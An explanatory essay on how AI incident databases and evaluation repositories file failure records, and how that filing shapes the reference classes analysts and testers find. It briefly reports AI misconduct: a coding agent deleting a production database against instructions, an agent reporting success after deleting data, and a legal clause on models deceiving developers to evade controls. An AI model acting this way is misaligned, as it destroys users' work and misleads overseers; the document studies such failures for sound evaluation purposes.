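# How the indexing of AI failure records shapes the reference classes that evaluators can find

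## Failure records, indexes and reference classes

A failure record describes one failure of an AI system, which may be an incident that harmed someone, a security flaw that a researcher reported, or a test run that a model failed. Several organisations collect these records, and each files them under its own headings, such as the product involved, the resulting harm or how the failure happened. These headings make up the collection's index. People who build, test or regulate AI systems search the collections for comparable cases. A tester wants to know what has gone wrong before in order to check for it, and a risk analyst wants to know how often it goes wrong. In statistics and philosophy, a reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to a new one. The index strongly influences which cases a searcher can find together, though it does not determine which ones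 are really comparable.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes an event from July 2025 in which a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands as well as writing code) on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. An archivist could file this under Replit, under data loss, or under unprompted destructive action by an agent. The Replit category would also hold other faults of the same product, whatever their nature. The data loss category would include cases where an attacker tricked a system into wiping files. The category for unprompted destructive action might include another company's agent that made payments nobody had asked for. A tester would write different tests depending on which category they started from.

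### Three kinds of store

Incident trackers collect public accounts of events in which an AI system contributed to harm, though they differ on whether to count near misses. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event into a single incident. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), the database held 869 incidents from 4,406 media reports in January 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor clusters news articles, while the curators of the AIAAIC repository select incidents and controversies by hand. MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to the AI Incident Database's records. The Agent Incident Registry covers only failures and security flaws that involve AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and Kumar and colleagues admitted 487 records to it.

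In a repository of evaluation results, a failure record is a test run in which a model did badly. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository in which each record covers one evaluation run: who ran it, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and, if the contributor supplies them, the model's individual answers. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 aggregate results, and it spans 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Researchers mainly want such a repository so that they can compare results without paying to rerun everything. Comparison is difficult because scores can depend on the testing software. In the paper's example, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with one piece of software and 48.8 with another on the same multiple-choice test, MMLU. Someone looking for failures will care most about the individual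 answers, since an average of 63.7 doesn't show which questions the model got wrong.

Vulnerability databases were built for ordinary software, well before anyone tracked AI incidents. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each disclosed flaw a permanent identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as the products affected. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that cause flaws. Security staff look up the products they run to learn what needs patching, while a researcher may look up a weakness to learn where else it has appeared. People who run AI trackers have borrowed from this design. The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled their identifiers on CVE and a US aviation accident database, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026). Kumar and colleagues followed CVE and CWE in keeping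 records separate from classifications, so a curator can revise a label without changing the identifier.

Many kinds of people consult AI incident trackers. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff of government safety institutes, civil society groups, industry practitioners and academic researchers, who consistently wanted to know which harms were growing and which were relevant to their own setting. Raw counts do not show this, because they also rise when more people use AI or more journalists write about it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) lists healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring among the fields where people have used the AI Incident Database for ethical risk assessment. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* used the database as a check on developers, comparing the risks they declare for their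 models with the harms it documents.

Test designers can use the records to find scenarios and to check a test suite's coverage. Kumar and colleagues checked the coverage of InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The cases covered three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, which are the points at which something can go wrong with an agent. Every case involved an attacker, but the registry held 92 failures without one. A team that relied only on InjecAgent would have had no reason to test whether an agent might wreck a database without an attacker's involvement. Kumar and colleagues claim only that their records can expose gaps in a test suite. The records cannot yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well.

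### The reference class problem

The difficulty of choosing comparable cases is much older than AI. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn asked how anyone could estimate the chance that an imaginary John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer living in India, would survive another year. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith belongs to all these classes and countless others, because every individual thing "has an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it". Nothing about Smith makes one class the proper one, so anyone who picks a class relies on something outside the case, such as a belief about what kills people.

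Venn thought the problem was minor when the classes nest inside one another, as Englishmen do within human beings and human beings within animals. A wide class contains many cases that have little in common with Smith, while a very narrow one contains close matches but very few of them. The enquirer therefore drops one attribute at a time until there are enough cases for a stable average, and accepts that they resemble Smith somewhat less.

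In Venn's harder example, the classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman, and a doctor cannot choose between them by preferring the more specific one, because neither class is narrower than the other. Venn concluded that the data leave the question open. A doctor might give more weight to the state of the man's lungs than to his birthplace, but that judgment would rest on medical knowledge that the two tables do not contain.

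Anyone who searches for comparable AI failures mostly faces the same problem as in the Madeira example. The failures of one model, the failures that destroyed data and the failures in which an agent acted unprompted are overlapping sets, and none contains the others. People who compare cases professionally don't agree in advance on which features to compare either. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that recommends past incidents to teams designing a new AI product. The system compared products with incidents on the similarity of their descriptions and on eight features, including the technology, the application domain and the intended users. None of these features was a harm or a failure mechanism. After 21 people tried the system, their comments led the researchers to add 13 more features, including harm categories, failure mechanisms and vulnerable groups. The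 paper notes that an incident in a distant domain may reveal a failure mechanism that matters for the new product.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its name. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949) he wrote that an event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result". His rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He thus treated nested classes much as Venn did. When classes cross, the rule requires statistics on their overlap, here consumptive Englishmen, but often nobody has collected them. Reichenbach held that no formal method can solve this, and that the only remedy is to collect more data on the overlap.

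Some philosophers think he gave up too soon. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, offers a way to combine two known frequencies when data on the overlap are missing. Call the frequencies $r_1$ and $r_2$. Form every pair that takes one member from each class, and keep only the pairs whose members agree, so that both have the property in question or both lack it. Among the pairs that remain, the share with the property is

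$$r^* = \frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}$$

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Sixty per cent of residents with south-facing flats own a car, and 40 per cent of third-floor residents do. Robert paired with himself must be an agreeing pair, since he cannot both own a car and not own one. Thorn argues that the set of agreeing pairs is more specific than either original class and so takes priority over both. The formula then gives a probability of one half that Robert owns a car.

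That seems sensible, but the formula leaves out how common car ownership is in the whole building. Suppose that a third of all residents own cars, and so do a third of those facing south and a third of those on the third floor. Neither fact about Robert then seems relevant, so one would expect the answer to stay at a third, but the formula gives one fifth. A defender could perhaps accept that, though it is an awkward result for a method meant for cases where little else is known.

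A more practical proposal comes from law, where each side can pick the reference class that suits it. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* suggests borrowing from model selection, the branch of statistics that weighs a model's fit to the data against its complexity. Analysts can then compare rival ways of classifying the cases by their results. This also seems the most promising approach for AI failures, provided the records are labelled under each rival classification. An analyst cannot find out whether a failure's mechanism predicts recurrence better than the AI model involved does if nobody has labelled the mechanisms.

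Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that the reference class problem arises for other theories of probability as well as for frequentism, which identifies a probability with a frequency in some class. The classical theory counts equally possible outcomes, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical theory, a probability measures how far some evidence supports a claim, so one has to specify the evidence. On the propensity theory, it measures the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and the same set-up can be described in more than one way. Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent set of beliefs, but then it is unclear why anyone should let such numbers guide a decision. If they require beliefs to track frequencies, they have to specify the class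 in which those frequencies are measured.

Hájek answers that probability always relates an outcome to a condition. On this view, the Replit failure has no unconditional probability of happening again. It has one probability given that the product is Replit and another given that an agent acted destructively unprompted, and the two need not conflict. He concedes that this does not solve the practical part of the problem, because a person who has to act still needs to know which probability to act on.

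### Reference class forecasting

Planners nevertheless have a routine for consulting past cases. In the late 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan a project focus on its particulars and so underestimate its cost, duration and risks. They recommended an "outside view", in which the planner looks first at how similar projects turned out. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, and the consultancy COWI turned this into official guidance for the UK Department for Transport. In this method, called reference class forecasting, planners choose a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within that distribution.

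In an early use of these steps, reviewers in 2004 compared a planned tram line in Edinburgh with past projects. The line's promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including a reserve of £64 million. The reviewers calculated that the promoters would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance.

Forecasters in aviation, shipping and epidemiology use past incidents in a similar way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice has barely begun in AI, where most existing work on incidents looks for patterns or causes. The reference class problem arises in the first of Flyvbjerg's steps, choosing the class, and careful work on the distribution afterwards cannot correct a bad choice.

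### Twelve invented records

Two measures from the study of search engines help to show what an index does to that first step. Recall is the share of all the relevant records that a search returns, and precision is the share of the returned records that are relevant:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant records returned}}{\text{all relevant records in the store}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant records returned}}{\text{all records returned}}$$

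A searcher can judge precision by reading the results, but recall is harder to judge because it also depends on relevant records that the search did not return.

Suppose a store holds records of twelve failures by three models, A, B and C. Each record has a harm label that says what was damaged and a mechanism label that says how the failure happened. "Injected instructions" means someone planted commands in material the model was reading. "Invented fact" means the model made something up and a person relied on it. The last column shows whether the same failure happened again later.

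| Record | Model | Harm | Mechanism | Recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | data loss | unprompted destructive action | yes |
| 2 | A | private data exposed | injected instructions | no |
| 3 | A | money lost | invented fact | no |
| 4 | A | data loss | injected instructions | no |
| 5 | B | data loss | unprompted destructive action | yes |
| 6 | B | private data exposed | unprompted destructive action | yes |
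| 7 | B | money lost | invented fact | no |
| 8 | B | data loss | invented fact | no |
| 9 | C | money lost | unprompted destructive action | no |
| 10 | C | private data exposed | injected instructions | yes |
| 11 | C | data loss | injected instructions | no |
| 12 | C | private data exposed | invented fact | no |

Now a new failure comes in. Model A has destroyed data without any prompting, and an analyst wants to know how likely this is to happen again. If the store files by model, the analyst gets records 1 to 4, of which one recurred. A store that files by harm returns five records with two recurrences, and one that files by mechanism returns four with three. The estimate is 25, 40 or 75 per cent, from the same twelve records and with no error in any of them. (Four or five cases are far too few for a serious estimate, but larger numbers would not remove the disagreement.)

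Only record 1 appears in all three sets. Suppose the mechanism class is the relevant one, because the habit of acting unprompted makes these failures recur. The relevant records are then 1, 5, 6 and 9, and the three indexes perform as follows.

| Index | Records returned | Recurred | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Data loss | 1, 4, 5, 8, 11 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 2/5 |
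| Unprompted destructive action | 1, 5, 6, 9 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |

Missing relevant records harms testing as well as the estimate. A tester who searches by harm finds records 1 and 5 and learns that agents sometimes destroy data without being asked. The search misses records 6 and 9, where the same behaviour exposed private data and lost money, so nothing in the results prompts the tester to check for those outcomes. A search by model finds only record 1, which makes the behaviour look like a quirk of model A.

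If every record carries all three labels, the analyst can follow Reichenbach and narrow the class, but the cases soon run out. Model A and data loss leave records 1 and 4, one of which recurred. Data loss and unprompted action leave records 1 and 5, both of which recurred. All three labels leave only record 1. Thorn's formula doesn't produce a single answer either, even if the analyst treats the small frequencies as exact. It gives 2/11, or about 18 per cent, from the model and harm figures, 50 per cent from model and mechanism, and 67 per cent from harm and mechanism, so the result still depends on which two indexes the analyst has. An analyst whose store files records by model alone has nothing to combine, and may not notice that the filing system has already fixed the reference class.

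The example's data are invented, so it does not show that filing by mechanism is best. A different last column could favour another index. Suppose that all four failures of model A had recurred, perhaps because its developer never repaired anything, and that none of the other eight had. The total is still four recurrences in twelve records, but filing by model now gives 4/4, filing by harm still gives 2/5, and filing by mechanism gives 1/4. Which of the two columns real failures resemble depends on AI systems and the firms that maintain them, and real records are needed to find out.

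## What is admitted as a record, and what counts as one

The twelve-record example took the contents of the store as given. In a real store, editors or lawmakers decide which events belong, and editors decide whether two similar events make one record or two. An analyst can't use any label to retrieve a failure that was left out, and any frequency calculated from the store depends on how many records the editors made from the same events.

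### Five admission rules

The AI Incident Database admits events in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Its editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm that would probably not have happened in much the same way without that system, a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Failures that occur only in testing normally don't qualify, so a tester who consults the database will find few of the failures that other testers have seen. The database describes its criteria as adaptive because the set of rules keeps growing, so an old record may have passed a somewhat different test from a new one.

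The OECD distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Hazards include near misses. A serious incident involves a death or a serious form of one of the listed harms.

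The AIAAIC repository has a looser rule. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it accepts controversies as well as sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm.

Legal reporting duties cover much less. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act must already have resulted in a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The reporting deadline is two days for an infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise.

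California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls. This counts even without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts this definition. An earlier version had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

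The table applies all five definitions to one near miss, as if each had been in force at the time, to show how far they diverge. The case is Incident 8 in the AI Incident Database, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that the database treats this as a near harm because the cars' behaviour would have caused harm if other factors in the environment had not prevented it.

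| Store or reporting duty | Would it hold the case? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | yes, as an incident | near harm qualifies |
| OECD monitor | yes, as a hazard | near misses are hazards |
| AIAAIC | probably | a public event that could have caused harm |
| EU AI Act | no | no serious harm occurred |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | no | no frontier model and no injury |

Someone who searched both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for "incidents" would find the case in only one of them.

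The AI Incident Database also counts only some near misses. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, and the event counts as near harm. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. An engineer studying why robots make such movements would want both cases. Researchers also can't use the database to estimate how often built-in safeguards succeed, because most of the successes are missing.

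The narrow legal class defined by SB 53 does not fit entirely inside the broad ones, because of the law's deception clause. A model that deceives its developer without harming anyone could trigger a report in California, but the AI Incident Database would probably not count the deception as an incident. The two classes overlap, like Venn's Englishmen and consumptives, but neither contains the other, so a searcher cannot get from one to the other just by narrowing the search.

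### Incidents, issues and variants

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls why the database's builders chose the word "incident". "Accident" would have left out intended harm, and "hazard" doesn't name an event. The drawback of this choice became clear within two years of the database's launch in 2020, as reports of risks that had not yet harmed anyone piled up in the review queue and the editors had nowhere to file them.

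*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier, called issues, for reports that fail the incident test. An issue is a harm that someone expects an AI system to cause, or one that may already have happened unnoticed. In the blog post announcing the change, McGregor and colleagues gave examples of such reports. One described how small alterations to street signs could fool a machine-learning system, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships without citing a specific case.

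Facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints was a harder case. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, and the editors were holding them as issues until someone documented a misidentified Palestinian. One could argue that the systems already qualified as an incident because their mere existence harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But, as McGregor and colleagues point out, someone could reply that the human operators would impose the same harms without the software. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without settling that argument.

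If every misidentification at the same checkpoints were reported and recorded as a separate incident, editors would soon have no time for anything else. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the variant, an incident with the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as one already on file. They expected to need it for text and image generators too, which can produce thousands of similar failures. Each variant gets a number attached to the original incident's number, so people can cite it separately.

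The current guide keeps the three conditions in slightly looser wording, such as "substantially similar" causes and harms. If nobody knows which system was involved, editors should normally link the two events as related. They may also create a new incident when filing the event as a variant would hide a distinct actor, place or institutional response. The Agent Incident Registry has its own merge rules.

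Variants matter for forecasts like the one in the twelve-record example. If an agent deletes a second database in the same way as the first, editors by default file the second deletion as a variant of the first, which spares them repetitive work. An analyst who counts only incidents will then see one event and no recurrence.

Merging can change proportions as well. Suppose a store holds ten incidents from ten different systems, and an eleventh system wrongly flags 40 people as criminals. The false flags make up 9 per cent of incidents (1 of 11) if they are filed as one incident with variants, and 80 per cent (40 of 50) if they are filed separately. The first figure suits questions about how many systems have failed in this way, and the second suits questions about how many people such failures have affected. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice between the two as an open problem.

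### How reports become incidents

Each incident record contains reports, which are usually news articles. The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, and the figures for January 2025 work out at about five reports per incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's rule, a later article, lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event counts as a new report on the existing incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, the investigation goes into the existing record. Without this rule, the incident count would largely reflect how long the press covered each event.

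Editors have more freedom with campaigns. They can record a disinformation operation as one incident if its actors, tools and targets are connected, and can give a single deepfake within it its own entry if the deepfake has a separately documented victim or date. Atherton and McGregor allow both entries, with a link between them, so a researcher who adds up incidents may count the same deepfake twice.

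Entries can cover very different amounts of harm. A single record covers all the families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of their children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between keeping such an event whole and giving each family its own record. Another entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, although other Tesla crashes have separate entries. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports often lack the technical details an editor needs to tell crashes apart.

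### Pooling three trackers

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had to decide what counts as one incident across the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They first joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article. A language model then screened the OECD entries that the other two trackers didn't cover and dropped those that involved no actual harm or no contribution from AI.

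Next, the researchers grouped records into candidate clusters if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries were similar. They measured similarity by the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors, which runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. This measure gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The threshold was only 0.2, so a cluster could easily contain several unrelated events.

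The language model then divided each cluster into incidents. The researchers instructed it to join records of the same occurrence, the same continuing episode, or a response to either, and to keep separate events of the same kind apart. When unsure, it had to leave records apart, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge loses an incident. The researchers did not let this step merge two records from the hand-curated trackers, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Instead, they compared pairs of those records with a similarity of at least 0.3 and accepted a match only if it won a majority of three runs.

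This produced 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. The instruction to keep doubtful records separate makes the total more likely to be too high than too low. The screening could let in a near miss that the AI Incident Database had admitted, but would have dropped one that appeared only in the OECD monitor.

Allmendinger and colleagues used the pool to check whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 risk types, and kept the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed both before and after the incident. In 50 per cent of these cases, the company did not mention the risk type in its filings either before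 or after. In 44.5 per cent it mentioned the risk type both times, and in 5.2 per cent only afterwards.

Filings covered the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, such as malfunctions and false output, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers argue that companies disclose a risk when someone can make them pay for it. That fits the pattern, but the researchers observed disclosures and not costs, so they cannot rule out that companies left out costly risks. The headline figure, the share that companies never disclosed, also depends on how broadly one defines a risk type. It falls from 50 to 42 per cent when seven broad domains replace the 24 types.

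The study also measures how an admission rule changes the mix of cases. Deliberate misuse made up 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the 1,901, largely because many reports of misuse name no company that provided or deployed the AI. The share of failures of AI systems themselves rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Anyone who used the smaller set to judge AI harm in general would badly underestimate misuse, even if every label were correct.

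### What news sourcing adds and removes

In their filings, companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act go to the authorities rather than the public. Trackers therefore rely mainly on journalists, along with court papers and other public documents. These sources cover events that companies have little reason to publicise. The 1,901 incidents include 169 harms to society at large, and company filings disclosed the risk type for only four of them.

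Journalists choose stories for their own reasons, however. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be over-represented. They expect the database to miss more of the harm that falls on marginalised groups or happens inside private organisations or through routine administration. These are experienced editors' judgments, and measuring the skew would require a complete list of AI harms, which nobody has.

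The admission rules also make diffuse harms harder to record as incidents. A crash has a date, a place and a victim, so it easily passes the test for a specific event. Paeth and colleagues contrast such cases with a report that YouTube had recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on the public might be considerable. The database did admit that case, but the current guide classes a study that finds a pattern without identifying individual events as an "issue" rather than an incident. A tester who looks only at incidents will therefore see too little of this kind of harm, and its scarcity there is not a good reason to leave it out of a test suite.

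### Broad or narrow admission

The main argument for admitting near misses and hazards is that they are common and can reveal a problem before it causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. It cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI is similar, which nobody has established, a database that admits only serious harms would omit most of the evidence about how failures begin.

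Such numbers can also be an argument against broad admission. A class with 300 near misses for every injury mostly describes near misses, which may differ from the injuries in ways that matter. The records may be less comparable, and somebody has to write and review all of them. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system, particularly if many of the reports are really product complaints.

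A high threshold doesn't guarantee good records if companies can argue about where it lies. When some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies failed to report cases in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim also describe car manufacturers that avoided handing over documents about defects by denying that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

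US aviation handles the trade-off with two tiers. Operators must report accidents, which involve death, injury or substantial damage, while reports of lesser incidents are usually voluntary. McGregor and colleagues modeled their distinction between incidents and issues on this system. For test design, it seems better to admit records broadly and mark their tiers clearly, since a searcher can ignore irrelevant hazards but cannot find ones that the editors rejected. Estimating how often serious harm occurs requires a narrower class, with a threshold that stays fixed over time.

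The tiers help only if people search both. The AI Incident Database lets users search incidents and issues together. If a car crashes because someone altered a stop sign, an investigator who searches only the incidents may find no precedent, even though the report on altered signs has been listed among the issues for years.

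## Filing by model: evaluation result repositories and developer records

The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that occur only in testing, so anyone looking for them must search the repositories that testers and developers keep. Testers and developers mostly file these records by model. A searcher looks up a model, usually together with a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them), and gets a score.

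### What a stored result contains

A record in the Every Eval Ever repository has fields for the model, the scores, any individual answers, the source of the result, the testing software, an identifier, two timestamps and the version of the format. Each score comes with the benchmark's name, its dataset, a note on how to read the number, and sometimes settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Batzner and colleagues recommend building the identifier from the benchmark's name, the model's name and the time the contributor created the record.

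A user can therefore look up all the results of one model, or every model's result on one benchmark, but not every run in which an agent destroyed data, because the main record has no field for why a model failed. Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if an existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others would likely be able to supply it. Causes would probably be hard for others to supply, since someone has to study a run to identify them. Contributors may add free-form details, but users can't search those reliably unless everyone uses the same words.

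HELM, a testing framework from Stanford, stores each run as a folder of files containing the settings, the prompts, the model's answers, a score for each answer and usually the average scores. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, stores more. According to the institute's *Log Dataframes*, analysts can turn Inspect's logs into tables with one row per run, test item, message or event.

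In Inspect logs, the status "error" means that the test software hit a runtime error, often a temporary one such as a network fault, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. An agent that deleted the wrong database and then reported success could leave a log with no error in it. A searcher who filtered for errors would then find the network faults but miss that run.

| Store | Main unit | What a user can look up | Closest thing to a cause of failure |
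|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | one evaluation run | model, benchmark, source, software, some settings | individual answers, if the contributor supplied them |
| HELM | one run folder | model, test scenario, settings, scores | answers and a score for each |
| Inspect | one log per run | task, model, scores, items, messages, events | error status for software faults, plus the full transcript |

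For agents, the most useful part of a repository is the transcript, which records what the model read, wrote and did at each step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. It published all the logs so that other researchers could study how the agents behaved.

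OpenEval instead organises its repository by test item. Each entry holds one item and the responses to it, so a question that many models get wrong appears as one entry with many failures. This helps evaluators spot a faulty question or a weakness that models share. But different questions that models fail for the same reason remain in separate entries.

Result repositories also have different counting rules from incident trackers. Every Eval Ever gives each run its own identifier, even if it repeats an earlier run, so analysts have to remove duplicates. Editors of the AI Incident Database instead group similar events as variants. A difference in the number of records between the two would therefore mostly reflect their counting rules.

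### Averages and transcripts

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. Its 40 failures might be any mix of giving up early, misreading the task and destroying data. The average score is the same whatever the mix, so a tester who has only the average cannot sort the failures by cause. With the transcripts, the tester can read the 40 failed runs and sort them under any headings, including ones that nobody had thought of when the runs took place.

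Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the individual scores with those HELM had published. On one reasoning benchmark, HELM had recorded scores of zero for Pythia, a family of open language models, but the answers behind those scores were empty. When the researchers reran the benchmark, the models gave answers and scored low but above zero. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to how the models had been run in the original test. Anyone who saw only the original scores would have counted them as a failure of reasoning.

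Most of Every Eval Ever probably cannot be corrected in this way, because about 71 per cent of its runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers usually report only averages.

### Putting labels on transcripts

Some researchers have labelled the failures in stored transcripts. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they used grounded theory, deriving categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They studied more than 200 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Poor specification of the task or system accounted for 42 per cent of failures, misalignment between agents for 37 per cent and inadequate checking of results for 21 per cent.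 These figures are shares of all the failures and don't measure how often a run fails. Cemri and colleagues also released a larger dataset, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts at more than 1,600 labelled transcripts.

None of the three groups corresponds to a model. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because some come from how the agents are organised. A repository that filed the same transcripts by model would have no heading for failures of that kind.

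Other researchers can reuse MAST's labels, but the labels don't always fit. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures it reports, in which groups of agents had to agree on a probability. In one group, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way, which fitted MAST's category for communication breakdown. In another, agents worked in sequence and the later ones never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, which fitted the category for inadequate checking. The third group drifted towards a compromise figure. No single category described that cleanly, so the paper named the nearest one. Three cases are too few to measure how often this happens, but evaluators can easily miss a failure filed under the nearest category if they expect to find it elsewhere.

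*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a taxonomy that allows several labels on one transcript, because several causes can interact. The paper covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, which makes sense for studying how errors spread but limits what one can conclude about causes. If agents ignored a message in half of the failed runs, one would also need to know how often they did so in successful runs before blaming the failures on ignored messages.

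The volume of text is another obstacle. Kapoor and Stroebl's logs are too long to label by hand, at 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 115,000 per run. According to Transluce's *Inspect* documentation, testers can load Inspect logs into Docent, a tool for analysing agents' transcripts. This lets them examine old runs for new kinds of failure without paying to repeat them.

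### What a model's name can tell a searcher

An advantage of filing by model is that it takes little judgement. Two people who disagree about why a model failed can usually agree on which model it was. Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged across the 31 reporting formats in their repository, the model's name was present 100 per cent of the time, the platform on which the model ran 27 per cent and the temperature setting 23 per cent. The name also identifies a company that can fix the problem and may know how many times people have used the model.

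However, the same model can be filed under more than one spelling. Every Eval Ever's list of its most tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. An exact search for either spelling would find only about half of these runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice, once with hyphens and once without.

Versions are harder, because a name like GPT-4o can refer to several dated releases. Every Eval Ever's software for importing Inspect logs looks for the exact release in the model's recorded output, but it can only use what the log contains. A dated release is a narrower class within its model family, as in Venn's easier examples, but the family's records may include failures that the developer fixed long ago. The same release can also behave differently on different platforms, and 98 per cent of the repository's rows don't identify the platform.

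Many failures also depend on more than the model. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Batzner and colleagues looked at Kapoor and Stroebl's results on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research. Switching to the Claude Code scaffold substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. If an analyst filed these failures by model, the difference between the two models' records would partly reflect the choice of scaffold.

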